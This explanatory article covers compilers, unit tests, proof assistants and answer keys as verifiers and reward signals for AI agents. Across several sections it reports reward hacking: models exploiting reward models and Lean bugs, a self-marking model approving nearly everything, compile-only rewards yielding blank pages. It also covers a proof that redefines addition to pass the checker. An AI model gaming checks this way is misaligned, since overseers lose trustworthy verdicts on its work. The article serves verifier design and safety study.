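# Compilers, unit tests, proof assistants and labelled data as checks on AI agents

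## What is a hard verifier, and how does an AI agent use one?

A hard verifier is a program or a fixed answer key that accepts or rejects a piece of work by rule, with no judgement by a person or a model. Compilers, unit tests, proof assistants and data sets labelled with the right answers are all hard verifiers. Programmers, mathematicians and researchers made most of these tools to catch their own mistakes. AI developers now run them in very large numbers to train language models and to check the work of AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading the output.

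Suppose an agent has to write a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. The function it submits mistakenly drops repeated values before sorting, so [2, 2, 1] comes out as [1, 2].

The compiler, which translates source text into something a machine can run, accepts this function. That establishes that the text is a legal program and, in a typed language, that the function takes and returns a list of numbers. Unit tests are small programs that check the function's behaviour by calling it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what the test's writer expected. The function passes tests on [3, 1, 2] and on the empty list. It would fail a test on [2, 2, 1], but no one wrote one. Passing tests establish correct behaviour only on the inputs tested. Because there are infinitely many possible lists, adding tests covers more of them but never all. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need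 Proofs Not Just Tests* makes the same point about coding benchmarks in general.

A proof covers every possible list. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people write theorems and proofs as code, and the software checks each proof automatically. The agent could state that for any input, the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, and try to prove it. The statement is false for the flawed function, so no valid proof exists. If the theorem required only ascending order, the flawed function would satisfy it, and so would a function that always returns an empty list. The last kind of check is an answer key. Someone has stored the right outputs for, say, 1,000 lists, and a script compares them with the function's outputs. If they match, the function agrees with the key on those 1,000 lists, including any entries where the key is wrong.

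All four checks depend on a specification, an exact statement of what the work must satisfy, which may be a set of tests, a theorem or a contract. All four can also make two kinds of error. A false pass occurs when the verifier accepts wrong work, such as when the flawed sort passes tests that contain no repeated values. A false fail occurs when the verifier rejects correct work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of a script that compares text and may reject 1/2 when the answer key contains 0.5, although the two numbers are equal.

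A soft verifier is a check that rests on judgement, usually that of a language model or a person grading the work. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used exact text matching for one set of questions, a symbolic checker for mathematics and program execution for code. For trivia and medical questions, it used a small Llama model, which received the question, the right answer and the candidate answer and had to reply YES or NO. This model is a soft verifier, even though the answer key was fixed and the model's settings made its replies almost perfectly repeatable, because nobody wrote down the rule by which it accepts "Paris, France" for "Paris".

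### Reward, feedback and gate

An agent's harness, the code that runs its tools and records the results, can run a verifier at several points. During training, the verdict becomes a reward, a score for each attempt that the model is trained to increase. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open family of language models, gives 400,000 attempts for one such training run on its 70-billion-parameter model.

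The agent uses the verifier's output as feedback while it works. For example, if the agent writes a sorting function that returns [1, 2] where a test expects [1, 2, 2], the test harness reports the mismatch and the agent edits the function. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites evidence that language models cannot reliably correct their own reasoning without outside help of this kind.

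After the agent finishes, the verifier can act as a gate. New code enters the product, or an answer counts on a benchmark, only if it passes. Developers also use gates to choose one of several attempts and to filter examples for later training.

The effect of a verifier's error depends on how the verifier is used. At a gate, a false pass lets one piece of wrong work through, and a false fail discards one piece of correct work or makes someone spend time reviewing it. In the feedback loop, a false fail leads the agent to change code that already worked, which may break it, while a false pass ends the work too early. Repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. Suppose a test suite accepts 2% of wrong attempts, and an agent that cannot solve the task keeps submitting until something passes. If its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false pass within 50 tries is 1 − 0.98^50,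 or 64%. For a programmer who submits only two wrong attempts, the chance is 4%.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that a wrong verifier used in training can repeatedly reward the same violation or reject a valid solution, and that the trained model carries the effects into tasks where that verifier never runs. How much a wrong verdict damages training depends largely on whether the model can learn to provoke it. In the worst cases, called reward hacking, the model gets the verifier's approval without doing the intended task.

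The same test suite often serves in more than one of these roles, which makes the later result weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that revised its code until the tests passed will pass the same tests at the gate. The gate adds information only if it includes checks the agent was not already trying to pass.

### How a verdict trains a model

*Tulu 3* introduced the name for training on such verdicts, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The recipe is short. Give the model a prompt, let it produce a response, run the verifier, and adjust the model so that responses which passed become more probable. Written out, training tries to maximise

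E[ v(x, y) ] − β · KL( model ‖ starting model )

Here x is the prompt, y is a response the model produced and v is the verifier's score, so the first term is the expected score. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift as the average, over the current model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's current probability to its probability under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

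In *Tulu 3*, a correct response earned 10 and an incorrect one 0, and the final 8-billion-parameter model used β = 0.05. If training has made a correct response a thousand times more probable, that response adds ln(1000) × 0.05, about 0.35, to the penalty. This is small compared with a reward of 10, but it discourages the model from producing strange text that doesn't improve its score. When the developers lowered β, the models moved further from where they started and their average over a range of benchmarks usually fell, even though the score on the training tasks held up. The gains from training were modest by later standards. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

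The penalty is common but optional. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) includes it in the objective, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes it as a common addition. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, defines the objective as the expected reward alone. Its verifier returns a single 0 or 1 for each completed run.

A raw score of 1 is hard to learn from, since it may mean that the model did well or merely that the task was easy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced what has become a standard remedy, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the rest of its group:

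advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the agent tries the sorting task 8 times and passes twice, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of the two passing attempts and lowers the probability of the six failing ones, each by a third as much. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

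| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This limits training on hard tasks. A model that solves a task once in a hundred tries will fail all 8 attempts 92% of the time, and those 8 verifier runs then have no effect on training. Some variants of the method drop such groups.

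The table also shows how much one verdict can affect training. A single pass among eight attempts gets the largest upward push, +2.65, whether or not the verifier was right to pass it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested the extreme case by replacing the verifier with a fair coin flip for each response. Rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 still produce advantages of +1, −1, +1, −1, and training proceeds on them. The same source notes that a response's advantage applies to every piece of text in it. A pointless detour in an agent's successful run is therefore reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

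### Hard and soft verifiers compared

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made this style of training popular, used answer checks for mathematics and a compiler with test cases for code. It did not use neural reward models, which are soft verifiers in the sense used here, for reasoning tasks because models had exploited them in large training runs. *Tulu 3* reached a similar view from a small experiment on GSM8K, where the verifier's score alone worked better than the verifier's score with a reward model's score added.

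*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares hard-coded checks with a language model judge more directly, using desktop software. It has 1,000 tasks across 33 applications, each with programs that read the application's state after the agent has finished. People judged 120 completed runs, and the programs and the language model scored the same runs. The model first read the agent's trace to find the steps that mattered, then looked at the screenshots from those steps. The hard-coded checks agreed with the human verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks, and the model judge on 95. On single checklist items the gap was smaller, 97.3% against 92.2%, but a task has about seven items on average, and one wrong item can change the whole verdict.

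Much of the difference came from the information each verifier had. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the result looks nearly right in a screenshot, but a program that reads the cell finds the mistake immediately. The experiment therefore compares screenshots with application state at least as much as it compares judgement with rules, and a model judge with access to the same state might well have done better.

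Two further details make the result a less clear win for hard checks. First, the hard checks had already been repaired, using a soft verifier to find their faults. Wei and colleagues ran 450 easy calibration tasks and compared the programs' verdicts with a language model's. They found some disagreement in 159 tasks. The program was at fault in 76 of these, and the repair procedure fixed 68. Before the repairs, the hard checks agreed with people 85.2% of the time on the comparison set, only about six points above the model judge. Second, the comparison covered only tasks that a program could fully check. It left out 17 tasks that failed this test, such as those that depended on whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joins the right two boxes.

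Rule-based checkers and language models make different errors when they check mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. On hard problems, where most attempts are wrong, a low rate of false passes matters far more than a low rate of false fails. At the reported rates, if half of 100 answers are right, the language model passes about 42 right answers and 17 wrong ones. If only 10 are right, it passes about 8 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so nearly four in five of the answers it accepts are wrong. The rule-based checker would pass about 9 right answers and no wrong ones.

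A hard verifier can still be wrong, and it repeats its author's mistakes every time it runs. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write executable verifiers for 222 agent tasks, then ran those verifiers on solutions of known quality. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. In one banking task, a verifier written by GPT-6 Astra rejected all nine valid solutions because it allowed only a fixed list of operations, which omitted a harmless look-up that the task permitted.

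Soft verifiers have two advantages, and the first is that they can judge a wider range of tasks. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the usual approach, which is to use rules wherever they can settle the question and a trained model for free-form answers and creative writing. I think *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) is fair in saying that model judges may be unreliable and that programs often lack the coverage realistic tasks need.

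*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model turns each prompt into a checklist and a model then marks each item. If the instructions are to write three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel", a response that manages two of these gets 2/3 instead of zero. Training on these marks alone raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by up to 11.1 points, and rule-based checks confirmed the gain. But when the model in training also did the marking, with no safeguards, it learned to approve almost everything. Its measured reward rose while its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps.

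The other advantage of a soft verifier is that it can give a graded score. Hard verifiers can do this too, by counting the checks that pass, as OpenComputer does, but the count can overstate how well an agent did. On OpenComputer, GPT-5.4 passed 88.4% of the checks on an average task but fully completed 68.3% of the tasks. A soft verifier can also grade work that has no list of checks, or give different scores to two attempts that fail the same checks.

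*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get finer grades from an ordinary language model. A typical model judge outputs the most probable whole-number score and ignores the probabilities of the others. Suppose it gives one attempt a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and another attempt a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1. The usual judge scores both attempts 4, while averaging over the probabilities gives 4.4 and 4.1. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the usual judge tied in 26.7% of comparisons and the averaged score never did. Averaging 16 evaluations raised the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher from 74.7% to 77.5%. Splitting the question into three criteria raised it to 78.3%, which still left more than one comparison in five wrong.

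That is good enough to help choose among finished attempts. With five attempts per task from GPT-5.5, a single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, the soft verifier's choice succeeded 86.5% of the time, and a perfect chooser would have reached 92.1%. Kwok and colleagues also used the score to break ties in groups where every attempt fails, since it can rank eight wrong solutions by the quality of their reasoning. On mathematics, this cut the training steps needed for a given accuracy by about a tenth, a small gain for a good deal of extra computation. The score should be used with some caution as a measure of progress, because it rose almost as steadily in failed runs (a rank correlation of 0.77 with the order of the steps) as in successful ones (0.85).

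### Ranking checks by strength

Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight tiers, based on whether a pass entails that the claim is true and how hard it is for an agent to pass without establishing the claim.

| Tier | Check | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| I | Sound formal verifier, such as a proof assistant | Theorem proving |
| II | Executable tests, rewards for checked steps | Coding agents |
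| III | Physical experiment or simulator | Automated laboratories, physics |
| IV | Grounding in citations and sources | Literature research |
| V | Proxy rewards and learned verifiers | Automated research loops |
| VI | Judgement of a human expert | Work shared between people and AI |
| VII | Agreement between agents, logs | Systems of several agents |
| VIII | The model's own judgement | Language models as judges |

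The proof of the sorting function belongs on tier I, and its tests belong on tier II, along with comparison against held-out answers. Compilation has no tier of its own, which seems reasonable because the flawed sort also compiles. According to the survey, most research by AI agents relies on tiers V to VIII, and the strongest checks are available in only a few fields.

The order in the middle of the ladder is open to dispute. Human experts rank below learned verifiers, but the survey itself stresses that learned verifiers are models that agents can game, and OpenComputer used human verdicts as the standard for judging everything else. The order makes more sense as a ranking of how automatic and independent a check is than of how often it is right. A careful expert can easily be more accurate than a test suite that checks little, but is also slower and easier to mislead with confident prose.

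The tiers apply to single claims, and one system usually makes several. An agent that controls a telescope gets a physical check on its choice of what to observe, but perhaps none on its interpretation of the resulting spectrum. A theorem-proving system has tier I support for the proof that Lean accepts. Ding and colleagues assign tier V or VIII to the earlier step, in which a model translated the problem from ordinary language into a formal statement.

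## What did the makers of these tools expect of their users?

Most of these tools are older than AI agents, and their makers had other users in mind. Compilers exist to translate source code, and they report mistakes such as misspelled names along the way. *Add a GCC Security policy* (Poyarekar, 2023) describes the GCC compilers as programs that process source code, call an assembler and a linker, and produce assembly or machine code.

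Modern unit tests go back to a small framework for the Smalltalk language. In *Simple Smalltalk Testing* (1994), Beck recommended that developers write their own tests, spend 25–50% of their time on them, and store them so they could compare later runs with earlier ones. This comparison catches regressions, things that used to work and no longer do.

Proof assistants help a person build a proof. Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013, and the Lean manual says it aims to combine the trust that comes from a small proof kernel, which checks each proof, with convenience and automation. Labelled data sets let researchers compare methods. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, describes a public collection of labelled images with standard scoring software and an annual competition.

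In their documentation, the makers of these tools assume that users want a correct result, make few attempts, read the output and know what the work is for, run the tool occasionally on their own machine, and have other safeguards besides the tool. No tool relies on all five assumptions equally.

### A user who wants the right answer

The clearest statement of these expectations is in the Lean manual's section on validating proofs, which divides proof attempts into two classes. An "honest" attempt aims to create a valid proof. Both the attempt and its tactics (commands that build proofs) may contain mistakes, but the attempt may not contain code that clearly serves only to get around the system, such as an option that skips the kernel's check. "Malicious" describes code that goes out of its way to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The manual includes "un-reviewed AI-generated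 proofs and programs" in this class.

Whether a proof belongs in the second class therefore depends on how much checking it needs, whatever its author's motive. Even a proof from a model that has never exploited anything belongs in that class until someone reviews it.

How much a passed check establishes in Lean depends on whether the proof may be malicious. In the everyday check, Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof. The marks protect against an unfinished proof of that theorem and against accidental bugs in tactics. According to the manual, they are meaningful only if the reader believes that the formal statement has its intended meaning, that the people who wrote the imported libraries are honest, and that nobody has used an unsound axiom, which would make false statements provable. For a proof that may be malicious, the manual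 recommends its strictest check, a tool named comparator.

The Lean manual is not quite consistent about when to use comparator. Its own definition calls for comparator on every unreviewed AI proof, but a later passage reserves such measures for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces and unaligned AI. The stricter reading is the sensible one for anyone running agents. *The State of Lean* (De Moura, 2026) lists this section of the manual among the new features of 2025, about twelve years after the project began.

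The developers of Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq, made a similar assumption when they rated their bugs. Their file *critical-bugs.md* lists serious errors, many of which could let the system accept a proof of a false statement. For many of these errors, they estimate the risk to an ordinary user. They call one bug "unprobable by chance" and rate the risk of another as "none" because exploiting it requires a specially crafted file. These ratings make sense if the user is a mathematician who doesn't want to prove something false, but they are much less reassuring if the user is an agent that earns a reward for every accepted proof and can write its own files.

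Compiler developers also expect that their input won't be malicious. Poyarekar warns that compiling untrusted source code can run arbitrary code and consume unlimited resources, and recommends compiling it in an isolated sandbox. The LLVM project, which includes the clang compiler, does not treat its language front ends as security-sensitive, and acknowledges in its policy that a malicious source file can make them run arbitrary code.

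The organisers of data competitions trusted their users less, because entrants wanted to win. PASCAL VOC (2007) gave out the test images without labels and planned to release the labels only after the challenge ended.

### A few attempts

ImageNet, another image-recognition competition, allowed two submissions a week to its test server. ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, roughly four times what the rule allowed. The organisers said this spoiled the comparison because a team could pick the best of many nearly identical systems by their test scores, and could also use the test data to decide which methods to develop next. They asked the team not to submit again for 12 months. A benchmark server at the Technical University of Munich has a stricter policy, under which researchers should evaluate only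 their final system on the test data.

Repeated attempts also make a false pass more likely, as in the earlier example of an agent that keeps submitting until something passes. The table repeats that calculation for a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong attempts, again assuming independent attempts.

| Wrong attempts | Chance of at least one false pass | Expected false passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.03 |
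| 50 | 39.5% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10 |

Someone who tries three times can reasonably ignore a 1% error rate, because the chance of at least one error is only about 3%. For 1,000 attempts to carry the same risk, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 33,000.

In practice, an agent's attempts are not independent. A fixed set of tests gives the same verdict on the same program, so an agent gains nothing by resubmitting an identical mistake. But an agent that reads the error messages can move towards whatever the verifier accepts, and training makes a rewarded false pass more likely to recur. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) describes how a model can find a bug in Lean by trying millions of things at random and then learn to exploit it repeatedly, without any conscious plan. The proposal came after a DeepSeek model seemed to have found a bug that hid Lean's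 usual warning about unfinished proofs.

Repeated attempts by people have done less damage than the ImageNet case might suggest. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred competitions on the Kaggle platform. Entrants could repeatedly check their progress against one held-out set, while a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The two rankings gave little evidence that entrants had substantially overfitted, or tuned their systems to the quirks of the first set. This is good evidence that test sets can stay reliable through a lot of honest reuse. It is weaker evidence about agents, because Kaggle entrants knew that a second set would decide the winner and so had good reason not to chase the first score too closely, while an agent rewarded on the first score does not.

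### Someone who reads the output

The Lean manual describes an error as a definite problem and a warning as a potential one. A theorem whose proof contains "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, normally produces only a warning. That works well for a person at an editor, who can see that the proof is unfinished, but a harness that looks only for errors would accept it.

A person also has to supply the intent. According to the Lean manual, Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not whether it is the intended statement. Rute gives a two-line example. The first line makes Lean treat a plus sign between natural numbers as multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts this, since 1 × 0 is 0. The file builds without error, and rechecking the stored proof and listing its axioms reveals no problem. Anyone who reads the theorem can see at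 once that something is wrong, but a script that records only whether the file passes won't detect it.

Beck writes that developers who choose a test configuration also choose what not to test. They know about these omissions and can allow for them when the tests pass. Beck also disliked tests that worked through the user interface, because a cosmetic change could produce twenty or thirty failures overnight, most of them in software that was working as expected. His testers could recognise these false fails, but doing so took much of their time.

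### Occasional runs, with other safeguards behind them

The Lean manual says that Lean is "designed for interactive use, rather than as a batch-mode system". Users write commands in a source file and see the results in their editor. Thorough checking can be slow, but this matters little if it happens only once. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Chris Bailey argued that replaying a whole development through the kernel suits a paper or a high-profile result, but not an AI training loop, where running costs also become a problem.

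A programmer who compiles her own code on her own computer has little to fear from it, but a harness that compiles thousands of programs written by a model is handling the untrusted input that GCC's policy warns about. Lean carries the same risk, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean is processing it.

Unit tests are an exception to the assumption that users would run a check only occasionally, because Beck wanted developers to run them again and again. His framework creates fresh data for each test so that one test cannot affect the next. He also expected other safeguards, and recommended that an independent tester write integration tests, which check how the parts of a program work together.

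Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, also relies on human review. In Rute's *What are all the checks in Mathlib* (2025), Yury Kudryashov said that the project relied on Lean's warning about "sorry", and that reviewers would reject a contribution that added an axiom. Mathlib had no automatic check that a theorem's statement was the expected one, because there was nothing to compare it with. He thought this worked well as long as nobody deliberately tried to fool the reviewers. Rute considered review the best safeguard Mathlib had, but worried that people would use AI to write Lean proofs in projects with much less careful review.

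Coq's bug list includes two unfixed bugs that affect the command for listing the assumptions behind a proof. The developers rate the risk as moderate for people who do not use Coq's separate checker, coqchk, and as none for people who do, because coqchk rejects the resulting file. An agent's harness that does not run coqchk is exposed to both bugs.

### Features that already suited machines

The tools' interfaces are the strongest evidence against the claim. Compilers and test runners return an exit code, which is zero on success, so build scripts can act on the result with nobody watching. Beck had developers write the expected result into the test as code instead of inspecting the output by eye, and noted that the tests could "run unobserved". Lean is designed for interactive use, but it also has a batch-mode compiler and a build system. A command-line build with no errors or warnings gives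 the same guarantees as the blue check marks in the editor.

Editors need messages that software can read, and agents can use the same messages. VS Code (2016) described a common protocol, based on the JSON data format, that lets one language server, a program that analyses code, work with many different tools. Lean uses an extended version of this protocol, and each of its messages includes a severity and a location in the source file. The Lean community also has a separate program for sending commands to Lean and reading the replies. In *interactive mode* (Young, 2023), Mario Carneiro described this program as "not really designed for humans".

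Another advantage of proof assistants is that they isolate the kernel. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, traces one design back about half a century to Robin Milner, who created the programming language ML for proof assistants. In this design, only the kernel's rules of inference can create a theorem, so a bug in the rest of the system cannot produce a false one. Lean achieves a similar separation by having the rest of the system generate a complete proof for the kernel to check. De Moura puts Lean's kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++. Lean can also export proofs as data so that a separately written program can check them again.

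Paulson doubts that a second checker adds much. He knows of no case where one caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. In July 2026 he described a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that both Lean's kernel and the external checker Nanoda had accepted. His objection weakens the case for relying on several checkers to make different mistakes. Exporting a proof still lets a harness check it on a machine the agent has never had access to.

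The maintainers of these tools have also begun to plan for less trustworthy users. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) proposed letting researchers query held-out data only through an algorithm whose answers barely change when any single example changes, which makes repeated use safer. Lean now has its own leaderboard for AI-written proofs, which uses comparator to check them. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions omits unsafe universe checking* treats one of the unfixed bugs on Coq's list as a security vulnerability, although the developers had recorded it as a moderate risk for users who skipped coqchk.

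The claim that nobody built these tools for machine use therefore holds only in part, and differently for each tool.

| Tool | Where the claim holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers | Developers expect source code from someone the user trusts | Scripts can run them and read the result |
| Unit tests | The team knows what the tests omit and has other checks | Beck designed them for frequent, unattended runs |
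| Proof assistants | Everyday checks expect honest authors and a reader who knows the intended theorem | The kernel checks proofs from code it does not need to trust |
| Labelled data sets | Organisers expect few submissions | Scoring is automatic, and organisers already guarded against cheating |

Machines have run most of these tools for decades, usually for people who wanted to know whether their work was right. An agent, however, may now be trained with passing the check as its goal. Of the parts described here, a proof kernel is the most reliable against such an agent, because its verdict does not depend on the honesty of whoever wrote the proof. The specification is the most vulnerable, because none of the four tools can check whether a theorem, a set of tests or an answer key expresses what the user wanted.

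## What does a successful compile tell an agent?

A compiler checks code against the rules of the programming language, which the compiler's user did not write. A successful compile therefore shows nothing about whether the code does its task, except where the programmer has expressed part of the task in types.

The compiler applies the rules roughly in order: syntax, then names, then types. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, give an unfinished TypeScript function that should return true if a piece of text is a whole number:

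```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

What comes next determines how far the program gets.

| Next characters | Check that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | Syntax | The bracket after parseInt is still open |
| `ber` | Names | The program defines nothing named "number" |
| `()` | Types | num is a number, and only functions can be called |
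| `, 10)` | Types | parseInt needs text, and num is a number |
| `.toString()` | None | This turns the number into text |

Rust's compiler also checks ownership. Each value has one owner, usually a variable. If a function passes ownership of a list to another function, the compiler rejects any later line that uses the list through the old variable. This helps stop a program from using memory it has already released, a mistake C compilers usually let through.

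Like the flawed sorting function, the following Rust function passes all of these checks and is still wrong. It should calculate a speed (f64 is an ordinary type for decimal numbers):

```
fn speed(distance: f64, time: f64) -> f64 {
    time / distance
}
```

For 100 metres in 20 seconds it returns 0.2 instead of 5. The compiler has no way to notice, because distance, time and speed all have the same type. A programmer can give them different ones:

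```
fn speed(distance: Metres, time: Seconds) -> MetresPerSecond {
    time / distance
}
```

If the programmer defines only one division for these types, metres by seconds, the compiler rejects the function. It would still accept a function that returned zero metres per second for every input, and only a language that proves contracts could rule that function out. The richer type also helps only if the agent has to keep it, because an agent free to choose its own types can remove the error message by going back to f64.

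### Compiling as a reward

A function that always returns zero will compile, so a model can earn a reward for compiling without attempting the task. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) describes a training run for web apps in which the reward came only from two hard verifiers, the compiler and a linter (a program that looks for mistakes without running the code). The share of validation programs that compiled rose to about 74%, but the apps displayed a blank page. One of them, a "Crop Rotation Planner", began with a plausible container and heading and then broke down into repeated, meaningless words. Adding a soft verifier, a language model that read the source and judged whether it accomplished the task, removed the problem.

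Compilers are more often used to give partial credit. *RLPF* (2026), which trains models to write fast programs, gives failed attempts −0.05 if they contain no program, 0 if the program doesn't compile, 0.05 if it compiles but crashes and 0.10 if it runs but gives the wrong output. Even these small amounts can matter, because group-relative training divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes their scale. Suppose that out of eight attempts, four don't compile and four give the wrong output. The standard formula gives the wrong outputs an advantage of +1.00, the same as correct solutions would get in a group where half the attempts passed.

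When one of the attempts is correct, however, training discourages programs that compile but give the wrong output. For example, if one attempt earns 1, three compile but give the wrong output and four don't compile, the advantages are +2.62, −0.20 and −0.51. Partial credit for compiling is therefore most likely to mislead training on tasks the model never solves.

*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that a static-checking reward, which never runs the code, improved three of the four models trained and cut training time by up to half for some. This is compatible with the blank pages, because the reward helps a model that already attempts the task to make fewer careless errors but does nothing to ensure that it keeps attempting the task.

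### Reading the messages

The LLVM Project Blog's *Amazing feats of Clang Error Recovery* (2010) describes a compiler's error and warning messages as hints that explain what is wrong so that the reader can fix it. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), giving agents access to a compiler cut the number of erroneous solutions from 948 to 334. Syntax errors fell by 75% and undefined references by 87%, since the messages for both point to a line and a specific repair. Errors involving Markdown formatting fell by only 35.7%.

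Compiler errors are less useful when there are too many of them or they point to the wrong place. If an agent misspells a type in a file that fifty other files include, the compiler may report errors in all fifty. Those errors take up space in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. The compiler reports the line where it could no longer continue, which may be well after the mistake. A missing bracket, for example, may produce an error only at the end of the file. If the agent changes what a function returns, the errors appear in the code that calls the function. An agent that goes straight to those lines will edit code that was fine.

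*ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of compile errors in whole repositories, separates finding the fault from fixing it. In one condition, the model receives the failing file, the diagnostics and every file that the real fix changed. In the other, an agent starts with only the raw error log and must find the fault itself.

Compilers often mark an error by printing a caret under the offending characters, which works only if the reader can see how the caret lines up with the code above it. *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting* (2026), on moving fixes between versions of a program, argues that such markers can confuse a model that reads text as a sequence of tokens. To avoid this, its system uses the compiler's structured output to give the model the faulty line, the faulty token and the error message.

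Agents also sometimes fail to recompile after introducing an error. *Trellis* (2026) tested three open-weight models and found that 24–37% of the attempts that produced a final patch had introduced at least one compile error along the way. Among attempts that ended with compile errors, 17–38% contained one that the agent never checked for because it did not recompile the affected file.

A harness can do this checking itself. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early system for repairing software, ran a linter on each edit and refused to save edits that introduced certain errors, such as broken syntax. By 2026, according to *SWE-Edit*, standard practice was to give the agent an editor that replaces one exact string with another and a command line on which it can compile if it chooses to. A harness shouldn't refuse every edit that doesn't compile, because a change that spans several files usually has to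 pass through states that don't compile. But *Trellis* found that 40–60% of successful repairs needed changes only within the originally edited passage, so a harness could often have the model fix the error before moving on.

### Types as a guide while writing

Mündler and colleagues run the check even earlier, as the model generates each token. Their method, type-constrained decoding, tests whether the program so far, including the proposed token, could still be completed into a well-typed one. If not, it discards the token and draws another. An ordinary type checker can't do this because it checks only whole programs. In the is_int example, the method has to establish that a number can still be converted to text through `.toString()`. It does this by searching for chains of operations that lead from the current type to the required one.

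About 94% of the compile errors in the models' TypeScript were type errors and only 6% were syntax errors, so types are the right target. On two sets of short programming problems, the method cut compile errors by 74.8% and 56.0%. It raised the number of programs that passed their tests by much less, 3.5% in relative terms, when the models wrote from scratch, but it improved repair of programs that didn't compile by 37%. The median problem took 39% longer on one set and 52% longer on the other.

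Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) later reached the opposite conclusion about correctness in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*. They tested the same constraints on the same six models and found that the models almost always produced more correct programs without them. Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of one problem set unaided and 72.3% under the constraints. The constraints cover only part of TypeScript. For example, TypeScript allows a program to call a helper function that is defined further down, but when a model tries to do this, the method rejects the call and forces the model into text it would rarely write. The model may then generate rambling text until it runs out of time or tokens.

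The two results are more compatible than they seem. Mündler and colleagues' tool did not cover the whole language, so they kept every program that compiled without constraints and used constraints only to retry those that failed. This can hardly lower the score, because a program that doesn't compile is already wrong. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program, including those that would have been fine without it. They also found that constraints covering a language's whole syntax help, by up to 54% for a model with 2 billion parameters but only 2.5% for one with 32 billion. For a strong model, it therefore makes more sense to generate code without constraints, compile it, and constrain at most the retry.

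### Does a stricter language help?

If compilers give useful feedback, agents might do better in languages whose compilers check more, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) compared agents in Python, which has no compulsory type check, and three stricter languages. GPT-5.5 solved 100% of the tasks in Python and 98% in Rust, but it used 2,630 output tokens per success in Rust, compared with 1,998 in Python. Gemma, a weaker model, did slightly better in Rust, solving 86% of the tasks with 29,190 tokens per success, compared with 84% and 31,768 in Python. But it solved only 62% in OCaml, which also has strict types. Strictness alone cannot explain these results. Familiarity probably matters more, since models have far less OCaml code to learn from.

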